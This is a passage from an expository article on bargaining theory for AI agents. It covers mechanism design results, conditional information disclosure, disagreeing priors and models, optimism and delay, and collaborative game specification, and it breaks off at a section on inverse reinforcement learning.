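The proof covers every form of bargaining, not only programs that ask for reports. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, one can build a program that asks both parties for their values, works out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carries out the result. If a party could gain by lying to the program, it could also have gained by behaving differently in the original game, so the game would not have been in equilibrium. This argument, called the revelation principle, allows theorists to study all bargaining games by studying honest reporting.

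The impossibility arises because keeping both firms honest would take more money than the trade produces. Suppose there is a sale whenever it is worthwhile. If Birch's value is v, the probability of a sale is also v. If Birch pretended that its value was slightly lower, it would get the same terms as a buyer with that lower value, but each purchase would be worth slightly more to it. To keep Birch honest, its expected gain must therefore rise with its value at a rate equal to the probability of a sale. Adding this up from zero gives an expected gain of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 of a million over all possible values. By the same reasoning, Alder must also gain at least 1/6 on average. Together they need at least 1/3, but a sale is worthwhile only half the time and is then worth 1/3 on average, so only 1/6 is available.

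Myerson and Satterthwaite also found the best any procedure can achieve with these values. Under the best procedure, a sale takes place only if Birch's value exceeds Alder's cost by at least 1/4. Since the gap d has a probability density of 1 − d, the expected gain is the integral of d·(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 0.141. The firms miss 7 of every 16 worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable ones, so the firms still get 84% of the possible gains.

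Suppose Alder is selling a machine to Birch. Both name a price at the same time, and if Birch's is at least as high as Alder's, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, Alder asks for two thirds of its cost plus 1/4, and Birch offers two thirds of its value plus 1/12. If the machine costs Alder 0.4 to give up and is worth 0.6 to Birch, Alder asks for about 0.52 and Birch offers about 0.48. They don't trade, although a sale would have gained them 0.2 between them. Economists call misstating a cost or value in this way shading, and experimenters have observed it in people.

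The result also applies to a sealed-bid intermediary like the one in Cognizant's demonstration. The intermediary can hide the traveller's limit from the hotel, but if the price depends on the stated limit, the traveller still has a reason to understate it.

The theorem requires some doubt about whether a deal is worthwhile. If Birch's lowest possible value exceeded Alder's highest possible cost, the firms could agree on any price in between and always trade. The theorem also requires every cost and value within the firms' ranges to be possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile sale. If every cost and value in between is also possible, however unlikely, no procedure is perfectly efficient. But if those costs and values are very unlikely, the fixed price still produces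 nearly all the gains from trade.

*The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) lists further conditions that weaken the result. In a market with many buyers and sellers, the loss per trader shrinks roughly in proportion to their number. Efficient trade may be possible if the parties can trade part of a good. If they can keep bargaining, they eventually make every worthwhile trade, but they lose at least as much from the delay as they would have from the missed deals. None of these conditions helps much when two companies negotiate over a single indivisible project.

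### Wilson's criticism and posted prices

The best procedure depends on the odds, so it works as intended only if the firms start from a common prior. The economist Robert Wilson criticised this kind of reliance in 1987. Crawford (2015) summarises Wilson's point in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*: optimal procedures are sensitive to assumptions about distributions and knowledge, but real institutions seldom respond to those assumptions.

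A mistaken prior can eliminate the advantage of the optimal procedure. Suppose Birch makes offers as above, but Alder wrongly thinks Birch's value could be as high as 1.5. Alder's best response is to ask for about 0.11 more than before. A sale then requires a gap of 5/12 instead of 1/4, and the expected gain falls from 0.141 to 0.104.

The firms can avoid this problem by fixing a price in advance and trading only if both accept it. Each firm then does best to accept exactly when it would gain, whatever it believes about the other. At a price of 1/2, they trade if Birch's value is above 1/2 and Alder's cost is below it. This happens a quarter of the time and yields an average gain of 1/2 when it does, so the expected gain is 1/8. That is 75% of the maximum possible gain of 1/6, and 89% of what the best procedure achieves when both firms have the right prior.

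Hagerty and Rogerson proved in *Robust Trading Mechanisms* (1987) that posted prices are essentially the only procedures that give both traders a dominant strategy. Birch would have a reason to misreport if Birch's report affected the price Birch pays, and so would Alder if Alder's report affected the price Alder receives. Since Alder receives exactly what Birch pays, the price cannot depend on either report.

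The argument relies on the requirement that the payments match. *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) presents a procedure that drops this requirement and has higher expected gains. *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* (Hagen and Hernando-Veciana, 2021) proves that when payments must match, the result also holds for several goods, among procedures that do not randomise. *Strategy-Proof Exchange* (Jackson and Barbera, 1995) shows something similar without money. In exchange economies like Hurwicz's, the procedures in which honesty is a dominant strategy amount to trading at a limited number of proportions set in advance.

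Someone still has to choose the price, and a bad choice can leave little expected gain, such as only 0.045 at a price of 0.9 in the example. But choosing a reasonable price requires much less information than the optimal procedure. Any price between 0.3 and 0.7 gives a higher expected gain than the optimal procedure with Alder's mistaken prior. More generally, McAfee proved that if the median of the buyer's value is higher than the median of the seller's cost, any price between the two medians yields at least half of the possible gains.

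Posted prices also suit agents that reason only a few steps. Crawford analysed traders who use the step-by-step reasoning described above for the electronic mail game. He found that when nobody knows how many steps the traders take, posted prices, which may be drawn at random, are the only procedure that keeps them honest.

### Outside money and early commitment

The firms can trade whenever it is worthwhile if an outsider subsidizes the sale. When there is a sale, Birch pays Alder's reported cost, Alder receives Birch's reported value, and the outsider covers the difference. A firm's report then affects whether there is a sale but not the price that firm pays or receives, so reporting honestly is a dominant strategy. The outsider pays 1/6 on average, which equals the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller average subsidy is enough.

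A broker who maximizes profit allows a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2. This halves the expected gains from trade, to 1/12, and the broker takes part of what remains.

The firms could fund the subsidy themselves if they committed to the procedure before either learned its own value. Each would expect to gain 1/6, so each could pay a fee of 1/12, and the two fees would cover the subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with showing that efficient procedures exist when parties cannot withdraw after learning their preferences. If Birch learns its value before committing, it will refuse to pay the fee whenever that value is below about 0.41, because it then expects to gain less than the fee. Two companies that plan to negotiate many times might be able to commit before either knows what a particular project is worth to it.

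### Parties who already know each other's preferences

Sometimes the parties know each other's preferences, but the court or program that must apply the agreed principle does not. The economist Eric Maskin found procedures for this case in 1977. As Postlewaite and Schmeidler describe them, each party reports everyone's preferences, including its own. If all the reports match, the procedure carries out the outcome the principle prescribes for those preferences. If they don't, further rules apply, which Maskin designed so that the parties agree in every equilibrium.

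Maskin showed that this works only for principles that satisfy a condition called monotonicity, which is also almost sufficient. Suppose a principle selects an outcome, and preferences then change, but no other outcome rises above the selected one in anyone's ranking. A monotonic principle still selects the original outcome. Other researchers have designed games specifically for bargaining solutions. Kıbrıs cites a class of games due to Miyagawa that covers solutions, such as Nash's, that maximise a suitable function of the parties' utilities.

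Maskin's procedures assume common knowledge of preferences. Postlewaite and Schmeidler call them highly discontinuous, meaning that a tiny deviation by one party can lead to a very bad outcome for all. In one version for exchange economies, a trader who does its part may lose everything it owns if another trader does not. If Birch reports that the northern site is worth 1.01 million to it and Alder reports 1 million, the procedure may treat an honest difference in estimates as a conflict. Including the parties' beliefs about each other's preferences in the model doesn't solve the problem, because the procedures Postlewaite and Schmeidler found for that case are discontinuous in the same way.

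These procedures could still help two agents that have learned each other's rewards and want a neutral program to enforce a deal, as long as their estimates match exactly. They also require each party to state its own preferences in full, which a company may not want to do if others could use the information in later negotiations.

### Proof instead of reports

So far the parties could only make unverifiable claims. If they can prove their private information, for example with audited accounts, they can no longer lie and can only choose what to withhold. They then often disclose everything.

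Suppose again that Birch's patent is worth either 6 or 9 million to Alder, and that Alder can prove which. If it is worth 6, Alder proves this so that Birch will not ask for more. If Alder proves nothing, Birch concludes that the patent is worth 9, so Birch learns the value either way. With more possible values, the buyer with the lowest value discloses first, then the buyer with the next lowest has a reason to distinguish itself from the higher-value buyers who remain silent, and so on. Economists call this unraveling.

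*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) discusses why unraveling can fail. Proof may be costly, or others may not know whether a party has any. Even if proof is free and everyone knows a party has it, that party may withhold it because it would also reveal something the counterpart could exploit.

Their example is a dispute between two countries over territory. Call the countries Norland and Sudland, and suppose the territory is worth 100. Norland proposes a split, and if Sudland refuses, they go to war, which costs each of them 10. Sudland would win with a probability of 80% if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak. Only Sudland knows which is true, and Norland thinks there is a 10% chance that the army is strong. (The numbers are illustrative; DiGiovanni and Clifton use general symbols.)

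A strong Sudland expects 70 from war, and a weak one expects 20. Norland therefore offers 20, which a weak Sudland accepts and a strong one refuses. The resulting war gives a strong Sudland 70 and Norland 10 on average, and wastes 20.

Sudland could invite inspectors to prove that its army is strong, but they would also discover which of two places in its defences is weak. If Norland attacks the weak place, it gains 10 and Sudland loses 30. If it attacks the other, Norland loses 20, so it will not attack without knowing which is weak. After an inspection, Norland would offer 70 and then attack the weak place, leaving a strong Sudland with 40. A strong Sudland therefore prefers to go to war without proving its strength.

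### Conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution makes disclosure conditional on what the other party has committed to do. Each party submits a device, a binding rule that can depend on the other party's device. The device determines whether the party discloses its private information and how it acts afterwards.

Suppose the countries agree that Sudland will get 80 if its army is strong and 20 if it is weak, and that Norland will not attack the weak point. They submit the following devices:

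1. If Norland has submitted the agreed device, Sudland's device admits the inspectors and accepts the agreed split. Otherwise, it admits nobody and goes to war.
2. If Sudland has submitted the agreed device, Norland's device proposes the split that matches the strength of Sudland's army, and does not attack. Otherwise, it offers Sudland nothing.

A strong Sudland now gets 80 instead of 70, a weak Sudland still gets 20, and Norland expects 74 instead of 73. Neither country gains by submitting a different device. If Norland did, it would face certain war, worth 55 to it on average, without learning where the weak point is. If Sudland did, it would have to fight, and would get 70 if strong or 20 if weak. The countries could not have reached this agreement through unverified reports, because a weak Sudland would have claimed to be strong.

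The general theorem covers any number of parties. A plan that specifies what the parties do for each combination of private information can be an equilibrium outcome if and only if each party, knowing its own information, expects at least as much from the plan as it could secure while the others punish it as severely as they can. The punishing parties share their information with one another but hide it from the party they are punishing. Unlike Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, this result does not require that parties be willing to report honestly without proof, so efficient plans can be achieved even where that theorem rules them out.

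Each device makes disclosure conditional on which device the other party submitted, not on what that device will do, so neither side has to wait for the other to disclose first. This condition makes the devices fragile. If Norland's programmers write the same policy in slightly different code, Sudland's device treats it as a different device and goes to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also designed a computer program that evaluates other programs by their behaviour. It simulates the counterpart's program and, if that program would disclose its information and keep to the plan, does the same. Since the counterpart's program may be simulating it in turn, the simulations could go on forever. To prevent this, the program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε at each level of simulation. A shared source of randomness ensures that all copies of the program do so at the same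 level.

A dishonest counterpart can exploit these moments of unconditional cooperation, but it can gain at most

δ = ū·((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where ū is the highest payoff that any party can get in the game. If ε is 1%, the most that a party can gain by cheating is about 2% of ū.

### What conditional disclosure assumes

The model assumes a common prior over the parties' private information. Since the parties disclose everything in equilibrium, they need the prior only to decide whether to take part. They hardly need it even for that in the territorial example, where Norland gets more under the plan than from war whether Sudland is weak (80 versus 60) or strong (20 versus 10), and so should take part whatever odds it assigns. But if a plan were worse than the punishment in some cases, parties with different priors could disagree about whether to join.

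The theorem also doesn't determine which plan the parties will choose. Norland might prefer to give a strong Sudland 75 instead of 80, and both plans can be equilibrium outcomes. If each country submits devices for its own preferred plan, they punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite Stastny and colleagues on this problem, and note that the parties would need to coordinate on a plan or be flexible about which one they accept.

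Most importantly, the parties must be able to prove their private information and show that their devices control what they do. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that neither human institutions nor current AI systems can do this to the degree required, and present their model as an ideal standard. A program's source code may reveal information that the program is supposed to disclose only conditionally, so they suggest separating the code for the strategy from the code that holds the private information. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure environment that releases only their devices' decisions and deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else. If the agents are neural networks, their commitments may be implicit in millions of parameters, and agents from different developers may be unable to read each other's commitments unless the developers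 coordinate.

Reward functions are also harder to verify than armies. Inspectors can count tanks. An agent might be able to prove which reward function it was trained on, but this would not prove what its principal wants. Suppose Alder is averse to risk and expects the program to apply Nash's solution. Under Crawford and Varian's result, Alder does best by reporting a linear utility function. If Alder has to prove its agent's reward function instead, it can train the agent on a linear one. The agent then discloses its reward function truthfully, and Alder gets the same share as if it had lied about its utility function.

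## Bargaining between parties with different models of the environment

Suppose Birch discloses its reward function and can prove that the disclosure is honest. Alder may still misjudge what Birch wants, because a reward function assigns numbers to the states of a particular model, and Alder's model may contain different states.

For example, Birch's agent might earn 1 for each million of profit and lose 0.1 for each day of power cuts. In Birch's simulator, the northern site brings Birch 2 million in profit and ten days of power cuts, and the southern site 2.5 million and five days. The sites are therefore worth 1 and 2 to Birch, as in the original table. Alder's simulator yields the same profits but has no variable for power cuts, so Alder has to translate the function into its own terms. If Alder simply drops the part about power cuts, the sites seem to be worth 2 and 2.5 to Birch. Under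 Nash's solution, Alder's agent then proposes the north for certain, while Birch's agent proposes a coin toss. They disagree although both use the same formula and the same reward function. (The example is a deduction from the definition of a reward function, not an experimental result.)

LiCalzi models a related problem that concerns concepts instead of rewards, in which two agents who classify the world differently bargain over a common classification. If they disagree only in one area, one agent's gain is the other's loss. If they disagree widely, then in the only equilibrium they relabel something both had classified the same way, although both would be better off leaving it alone.

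Birch could give Alder its whole simulator along with its reward function. Alder could then compute everything that Birch computes, but would have to decide whether to believe the results. Proof helps less here than it did with Sudland's army, because Birch can prove what its simulator predicts but not that the prediction is right.

### The prior selection problem

Two firms can also use the same list of states but assign them different probabilities. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton 2020) calls the resulting difficulty the prior selection problem. The standard analysis of games with private information requires a common prior, but many priors may be reasonable, and agents from separate developers will not choose the same one by default.

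Clifton illustrates the problem with a threat. Suppose Birch demands 2 million from Alder and threatens to sue if Alder refuses. A lawsuit would cost Alder 10 million and would hurt Birch too. Birch may have irrevocably instructed its agent to sue, or it may be bluffing, and Alder cannot tell which. (The numbers are illustrative; Clifton gives the general conditions.)

If Alder thinks that Birch is committed to suing with probability p, it expects to lose 10p million by refusing and 2 million by paying, so it pays only if p is above 0.2. Birch will commit only if it expects Alder to pay, so its decision depends on its guess about Alder's p. Suppose Birch guesses 0.5 and commits, but Alder's p is 0.1. Alder refuses, because it expects to lose only 1 million by doing so. Birch's agent then sues, and Alder loses 10 million.

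In general, a committed party ends up carrying out its threat when

p_Th > V(give in) / V(carry out) > p_Ta.

Here p_Ta is the probability the target assigns to commitment, and p_Th is the threatener's estimate of that probability. The V terms are the target's utilities, −2 and −10 in the example. If p_Th and p_Ta are equal, this cannot happen, because Alder pays when they are above 0.2 and Birch does not commit when they are below 0.2.

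Birch knows exactly what Alder would lose in each case, so common knowledge of rewards would not have prevented the lawsuit. Alder could also refuse to pay while being right about the odds. If one such threat in ten is serious, refusing all ten costs Alder 10 million and paying every time costs 20 million. The example assumes that Alder learns nothing from the threat itself about whether it is serious, which would be true if bluffers made the same threats as committed parties.

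The firms don't need to agree fully on a prior. If Birch guesses that Alder's p is 0.5 when it is 0.3, Alder pays and nobody sues. Underestimating Alder's p is also harmless here, because Birch then makes no threat. Birch only needs to avoid thinking Alder is above the threshold when Alder is below it.

Clifton suggests that principals could agree in advance on how their agents will form such beliefs, at least for encounters with high stakes. They could agree on a measure of how well a probability fits the data that both sides can observe, and use the probability that fits best. If the measure is squared error, and 6 of 40 past threateners turned out to be committed, the agreed probability is 6/40, or 0.15, and Birch makes no threat. Averaging the two agents' reported probabilities would not work, because Alder would gain by understating its own.

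The principals would still have to agree on the measure and the data. If 3 of the latest 10 threateners were committed, Birch would prefer to count only those 10, since a probability of 0.3 would make its threat work. This kind of dispute would be less likely if the firms reached an agreement before either knew which of them would be threatening the other.

### An objection to the framing

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to this framing in the comments on *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*. He saw the underlying problem as each agent not knowing who its partner is, with differing priors being only one instance of it. He worried that analyzing the problem in terms of priors and equilibria would encourage solutions that work only for optimal agents.

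Shah also argued that two agents cannot both have a complete and correct probabilistic model of each other. Alder's model of Birch would have to include Birch's model of Alder, so Alder would in effect need a model of itself. Shah added that it would often be enough for one agent to understand the other. In the lawsuit example, Birch would not have committed itself if it had known that Alder's p was 0.1.

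Michael Dennis, another commenter, replied that game theorists usually avoid the regress by giving both agents beliefs about a single set of possible worlds, where each world specifies the external facts and the contents of both agents' memories. Each agent's beliefs about the other's beliefs then follow from its beliefs about the worlds. The agents need to share the list of worlds but not the probabilities. Clifton agreed that a common prior stops the regress, but said that somebody still has to choose it. He thought the main benefit of the formal treatment was to show that the problem remains even after everything has been formalized.

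They also disagreed about how much advance coordination is realistic. Clifton pointed out that principals can design their agents to know the relevant facts about one another. Shah replied that principals who could coordinate so fully might as well deploy a single agent. A third commenter described a middle case where principals can exchange some information beforehand, but far too little to cover every situation their agents might meet. Two companies seem most likely to be in this position, and they can use both approaches. They can agree on a few priors in advance and, for everything else, train their agents to cope with unfamiliar partners.

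### Why the same data can lead to different beliefs

Developers might hope that agents will come to agree as they gather evidence. According to *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), economists most often defend the assumption of similar priors by arguing that enough shared experience will eliminate disagreement.

Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that if people start from a common prior and their current beliefs are common knowledge, those beliefs must be identical. Liang (2019), in *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians*, points out that this is hard to reconcile with how people behave. Investors, for example, openly disagree about what a company's earnings announcement means. Liang refers readers to a 1995 survey by Stephen Morris for the main conceptual points in the debate over the common prior assumption. Her own argument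 is that even if learning eventually leads to common beliefs, people have to act while they still have limited data.

Liang therefore replaces the common prior with a set of reasonable methods for drawing conclusions from data. The players see the same data, and each holds a belief that one of these methods would produce. Each is certain that the other's belief also comes from the set, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on, but neither knows which method the other uses.

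In one of her examples, a seller owns a good worth either 0 or 1, and neither the seller nor the buyer knows which. The seller can pay a fee to enter a market and offer the good at a fixed price. With a common prior, the seller never enters. A sale happens only if the buyer thinks the good is worth at least the price and the seller thinks it is worth at most the price. If they share one estimate, they can trade only if that estimate equals the price, and then the seller is better off keeping the good and saving the fee.

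Now suppose the traders study the same records of past goods. Each good has several measured attributes and is worth 1 only if they all fall within certain ranges, which the traders must infer. With ten attributes and twenty past goods, Liang calculates a 99% probability that the records allow beliefs under which the seller would reasonably enter. Many rules fit so few records, and they can assign different values to the good for sale. The probability falls towards zero as the traders see more goods, and rises towards one as the number of attributes grows.

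However many records the traders have, they may still hold beliefs under which the seller stays out, so the 99% is not the probability of a sale. But a forecast for a new plant resembles the case where disagreement is easy to sustain, because the forecast depends on many attributes and the firms have only a few existing plants to compare with the new one.

Her second example involves two neighbouring states in an epidemic. If both governors impose a strong lockdown, each state bears a cost of 1. A weak lockdown costs a state β, the growth rate of the disease, whatever its neighbour does. A state that imposes a strong lockdown alone bears both costs, 1 + β. If β is 2, both states do best with strong lockdowns, but each governor will impose one only if the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. Both governors see the same case counts, but one who is sure that the disease spreads fast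 may still choose the weak lockdown for fear that the other has interpreted the counts differently.

The risk shrinks as the data improve. Suppose both governors' estimates of β lie within the usual 95% confidence interval, and both are certain of this. Liang finds that with 100 days of counts and moderate noise, the probability that a strong lockdown is a reasonable choice under every belief she allows is at least 99%. Fewer days or noisier counts reduce this probability.

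More data may not help if the set of acceptable estimation methods is too large, because some method in it will always be slow to learn. Principals who pool their data would therefore benefit from agreeing on which methods are acceptable. This is a weaker requirement than agreeing on a prior, and they could meet it without revealing what they want.

### When each side plays a different game

Dennis's answer to Shah requires the agents to share a list of possible worlds. If they do not, they may be analysing different games. Clifton mentions this more general problem in a footnote to *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* and points to work on hypergames, including a 1980 paper by P. G. Bennett. In a hypergame, each player has its own version of the game and chooses a strategy for it.

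Suppose Birch could gain 1.5 million by building a small plant by itself in the east, but Alder's model does not include this possibility. Alder proposes a plant in the north with a small payment that brings Birch's gain to 1.2 million. In Alder's game, Birch should accept because it would gain nothing by refusing, but in Birch's game, refusing is better by 0.3 million.

Alder's model assigns the eastern plant zero probability, so Alder cannot infer it however often Birch refuses. If Alder had merely thought the plant unlikely, it could have taken Birch's refusal as evidence for the plant and raised its offer. Instead, Alder will look for an explanation that its model contains, such as a bluff, and may hold out when it should give way. Alder could protect itself by reserving some probability for possibilities it has not thought of. It would then know that a stubborn counterpart may have a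 reason that Alder cannot identify.

Birch could tell Alder about the eastern plant, and Alder could add it to its model. But Birch would gain by making up such a plant, so Alder has the same reason to doubt Birch as it would if Birch made an unverified claim about an outside offer.

### Optimism about the outcome without a deal

Differences in belief can rule out a deal directly when each side expects to do well without one. Yildiz (2010) reviews a simple model of this in *Bargaining with Optimism*. Suppose Birch has sued Alder for 10 million, and a trial would cost each firm 1 million in legal fees. Birch thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, while Alder puts Birch's chance at 40%. Birch expects to gain 6 million from a trial and will not settle for less, but Alder expects to lose only 5 million and will not pay more. They go to court and spend 2 million that a settlement would have saved.

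In general, no settlement satisfies both sides if

p₁ − p₂ > (c₁ + c₂) / J,

where p₁ and p₂ are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chances, c₁ and c₂ are their legal costs, and J is the sum at stake. In the example, the difference in estimates is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.2. Both firms care only about money, and both know it. They may know each other's estimates as well. Each then thinks that the other is simply mistaken.

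The terms of a deal can sometimes make the disagreement harmless. Yildiz describes contracts in which litigants go to trial but agree that the defendant will pay a high amount if it loses and a low amount if it wins. Each side can bet on its own forecast without risking an extreme award.

Alder and Birch could do something similar with their joint project. In the earlier case of conflicting simulators, Alder's simulator forecast gains in the north of 4 million for Alder and 1 million for Birch, while Birch's simulator forecast half as much for each. Both firms agreed that the south would bring them 2 million each. Suppose Alder guarantees Birch 2.2 million in the north and makes up any shortfall. Birch then prefers the north whatever its simulator predicts. By Alder's forecast, Alder pays Birch 1.2 million and keeps 2.8 million, so it also prefers the north, and the firms can agree on a site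 despite their different forecasts. Birch must trust Alder to pay, however, because by Birch's forecast the deal leaves Alder with only 0.3 million.

### Why lasting optimism can speed up agreement

A trial ends the dispute, but in many negotiations the parties are optimistic about the terms they will get if they keep bargaining. Yildiz showed in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003) that more of this optimism can reduce delay.

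Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, are dividing 1 million, which shrinks by 30% each month until they agree. Each month, one firm is chosen at random to make an offer. Each firm is certain that it will make all the offers from next month on, and both know that they disagree about this. If they have only two months, they will not agree in the first. Whoever makes the offer in the second month can take everything that is left, because the other firm would otherwise get nothing. Each firm therefore expects 0.7 million from waiting, so they would need 1.4 million to agree in the first month.

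With four months available, they agree at once. The reasoning runs backwards from the last month:

1. In month 4, the firm that makes the offer takes everything.
2. In month 3, each firm expects to take everything in month 4. This is worth 70% of the current sum to each, so they do not agree.
3. In month 2, both know that they will not agree in month 3. Waiting therefore means waiting until month 4, which is worth 49% of the current sum. The firm that makes the offer gives the other 49% and keeps 51%.
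4. In month 1, each firm expects to get 51% in month 2, which is worth about 36% today. The firm that makes the offer gives the other 36%, and the other accepts.

In month 1, each firm is still certain that it will make the offer in month 2. But by then both firms will be so optimistic about later months that making the offer will be worth only two percentage points more than receiving it, so neither firm has much reason to wait.

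Yildiz proves a general theorem for cases where both firms' beliefs about who will make each offer do not depend on who made the earlier ones. For instance, when the sum shrinks by 10% a round, two firms agree immediately if both know they will remain optimistic for the next eight rounds. They need not be equally optimistic throughout.

The theorem drops the common prior but keeps another strong assumption, that each firm's beliefs are common knowledge. Yildiz points out that without the second assumption, the firms would try to appear more optimistic than they are, since a more optimistic party gets a better deal, and he expects this would cause delay. For the theorem to apply to two principals with different simulators, each would therefore need to know what the other's simulator predicts, which is close to the disclosure that rivals have reason to avoid.

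The result has other limits. A party that is optimistic about an outside option it intends to take may wait for it, no matter how optimistic the other side remains. Yildiz credits Ali (2006) with showing that even lasting optimism can cause delay when there are more than two parties. This delay vanishes as offers become more frequent.

When a deadline is near, the parties may also wait until the last moment, because whoever makes the final offer has a large advantage and each expects to make it. By waiting, they can lose about half of what they are dividing, according to Yildiz.

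Learning is probably the most important exception for artificial agents, which may revise their models throughout a negotiation. Suppose Alder's simulator predicts strong sales in the north and Birch's predicts weak ones. Each firm expects the next sales figures to support its prediction and make the other firm more willing to compromise, so both wait. Yildiz analysed this motive in a later paper. The firms settle once new evidence arrives too slowly to be worth waiting for, by which time they may have lost about 17% of the value. Unlike delays caused by private information, this delay is certain from the start, and both firms can foresee it.

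### Uncertainty about the other side's strategy

In Yildiz's model, the firms disagree about who will make the offers, but each can predict how the other will respond to an offer. Friedenberg found late agreements in the reverse case, where the bargainers agree about the environment but each is unsure how the other would respond to an unexpected move.

In her account, the cause is second-order optimism, meaning one party's beliefs about how optimistic the other will become. Alder may be willing to make a generous offer today, but it will hold the offer back if it fears that Birch would respond by expecting even better terms tomorrow. The offer would surprise Birch, and the payoffs don't determine what Birch should conclude from a surprise.

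Friedenberg (2019), in *Supplement to “Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty”*, explains why it is hard to blame a breakdown in a long bargaining relationship on ignorance of preferences. A firm that has negotiated with the same union for years has probably learned how its members value wages against benefits. If the union has ever made a concession, the firm also knows that the union can make one. Ignorance could still explain a new breakdown if those preferences have changed or the union has a new leader with different incentives. Companies whose agents bargain repeatedly may similarly learn each other's rewards fairly well and still fail to agree.

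Bargaining parties may choose not to learn each other's strategies. DiGiovanni's June 2026 post *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that can make binding commitments before they bargain. Suppose two such agents, Alder and Birch, are dividing a resource, and Birch could commit itself to demanding 70% of it. Birch benefits only if Alder hears about the commitment in time to give way. Alder can therefore protect itself by refusing to receive messages until it has made its own commitment, perhaps to accept no less than 50%. If Birch reasons the same way, the two may end up with incompatible demands that neither can withdraw.

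DiGiovanni's model assumes that agents have no private information, but not that they have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments or reach an equilibrium. He acknowledges that real agents will have some private information, but does not expect it to change which measures against conflict are most promising. He does not argue for this in detail in the post. If he is right, common knowledge of rewards matters less than agents' beliefs about each other's commitments.

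### Collaborative game specification

If separate models cause failures, agents could try to build a joint model before they bargain, as negotiators of some treaties have done. Clifton proposes a family of procedures for this, called collaborative game specification, in which the agents report their models, combine them, and apply an agreed principle to the result.

Averaging the conflicting simulators' forecasts for the north gives gains of 3 and 0.75, a total of 3.75, which is less than the 4 available in the south, so both agents can now propose the south. But each firm has a reason to distort its forecast, just as it has a reason to misreport its preferences. If Alder had reported 5 and 1.25 instead of 4 and 1, the average total would have been about 4.4, and the agents would have chosen the north.

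Clifton tests a simple version in a game of Chicken, where each agent can stand firm or give way. Each does best if it stands firm and the other gives way, but they end up in conflict if both stand firm. The agents want to play whichever of the two peaceful outcomes has the higher total payoff, but each sees the payoffs with a random error, which represents the agents' different methods of estimation. If each agent acts on its own estimate, both stand firm a quarter of the time.

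The procedure has four steps:

1. Each agent privately estimates the payoffs.
2. Each reports its estimate, possibly after distorting it in its own favour.
3. If the two reports differ by more than a fixed cutoff, the agents refuse to combine them, and each acts on its own estimate.
4. Otherwise they average the reported payoffs and play the equilibrium with the highest total.

Suppose a positive number means that Alder should stand firm and a negative number means that Birch should. Alder's estimate is 0.3 and Birch's is −0.4. If each acts on its own estimate, both stand firm. If they report their estimates honestly and act on the average, −0.05, Birch stands firm and Alder gives way. If each exaggerates by 0.5, they report 0.8 and −0.9, and the average is still −0.05.

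In the simulation, each principal chose how much its agent should distort its reports, from zero to σ, a measure of error size that Clifton set at 0.5. He ran 1,000 replicates to estimate what each pair of choices would earn, and found exactly one equilibrium between the principals. The agents combined their reports if they differed by less than 8σ, a cutoff Clifton chose by trial and error. He writes that real training would involve searching for the best cutoff.

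The cutoff is meant to make lying risky. In the example, exaggeration increases the difference between the reports from 0.7 to 1.7. With a cutoff of 1.5, the honest agents would have agreed, while the dishonest ones would have fallen back on their own estimates and ended up in conflict.

A cutoff that deters lying also rules out some honest reports. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The table shows how often the agents would refuse to combine their reports if the cutoff were 3σ.

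| Reports | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Both honest | 3% |
| One exaggerates by σ | 8% |
| Both exaggerate by σ | 24% |

An agent that sees a large difference cannot tell whether the other has lied or has made an unusually large honest error. If it always assumed the error was honest, the other could exaggerate without limit. So it has to refuse in some cases where both were honest, and some of those refusals end in conflict. Clifton therefore concludes that agents using the procedure will sometimes fail to agree on a model even in equilibrium.

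Under the same assumption about the errors, the simulation's cutoff of 8σ would hardly deter exaggeration. Even if both agents exaggerated by σ, they would refuse less than once in 50,000 attempts. Both principals would then choose the largest distortion available, and the distortions would cancel out. The cutoff would matter more if agents could exaggerate further, or if one side could exaggerate more than the other.

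Real agents would have to exchange full models instead of single numbers. Clifton suggests that humans might teach an AI system the procedure by example, but they would struggle to write down such complicated models. Developers could instead try to extract a model from a trained agent's behaviour, and use a high-quality simulator to find which ways of reporting serve the agent best.

Agents that share a joint model can still end up in conflict. If the model contains private information about strength, for example, its equilibrium may include fighting. The agents may also agree on a model that is wrong. Clifton gives the example of states that underestimate the risk of a false alarm about a nuclear attack. They might agree to keep their weapons on sensitive triggers, believing that an accidental launch is almost impossible.

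The procedure also moves part of the problem from the agents to their developers. Clifton's formal account assumes that both principals train their agents on the same distribution of environments. It also assumes that the agents face the same distribution after deployment, which he calls extremely unrealistic. The shared distribution serves as the common prior, so the developers would have to agree on it, and on which equilibrium to train for, before their agents could use the procedure.

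## Inferring a counterpart's rewards from its behaviour

If Birch discloses nothing, Alder may still be able to infer what Birch wants from how Birch behaves. Methods for doing this are called inverse reinforcement learning. They start with recorded behaviour and search for reward functions that would explain it, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

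The main obstacle is that a reward function may be unidentifiable from a given kind of data. This happens when another reward function predicts exactly the same observations, so even unlimited data of that kind could not rule it out.

### One behaviour, many explanations

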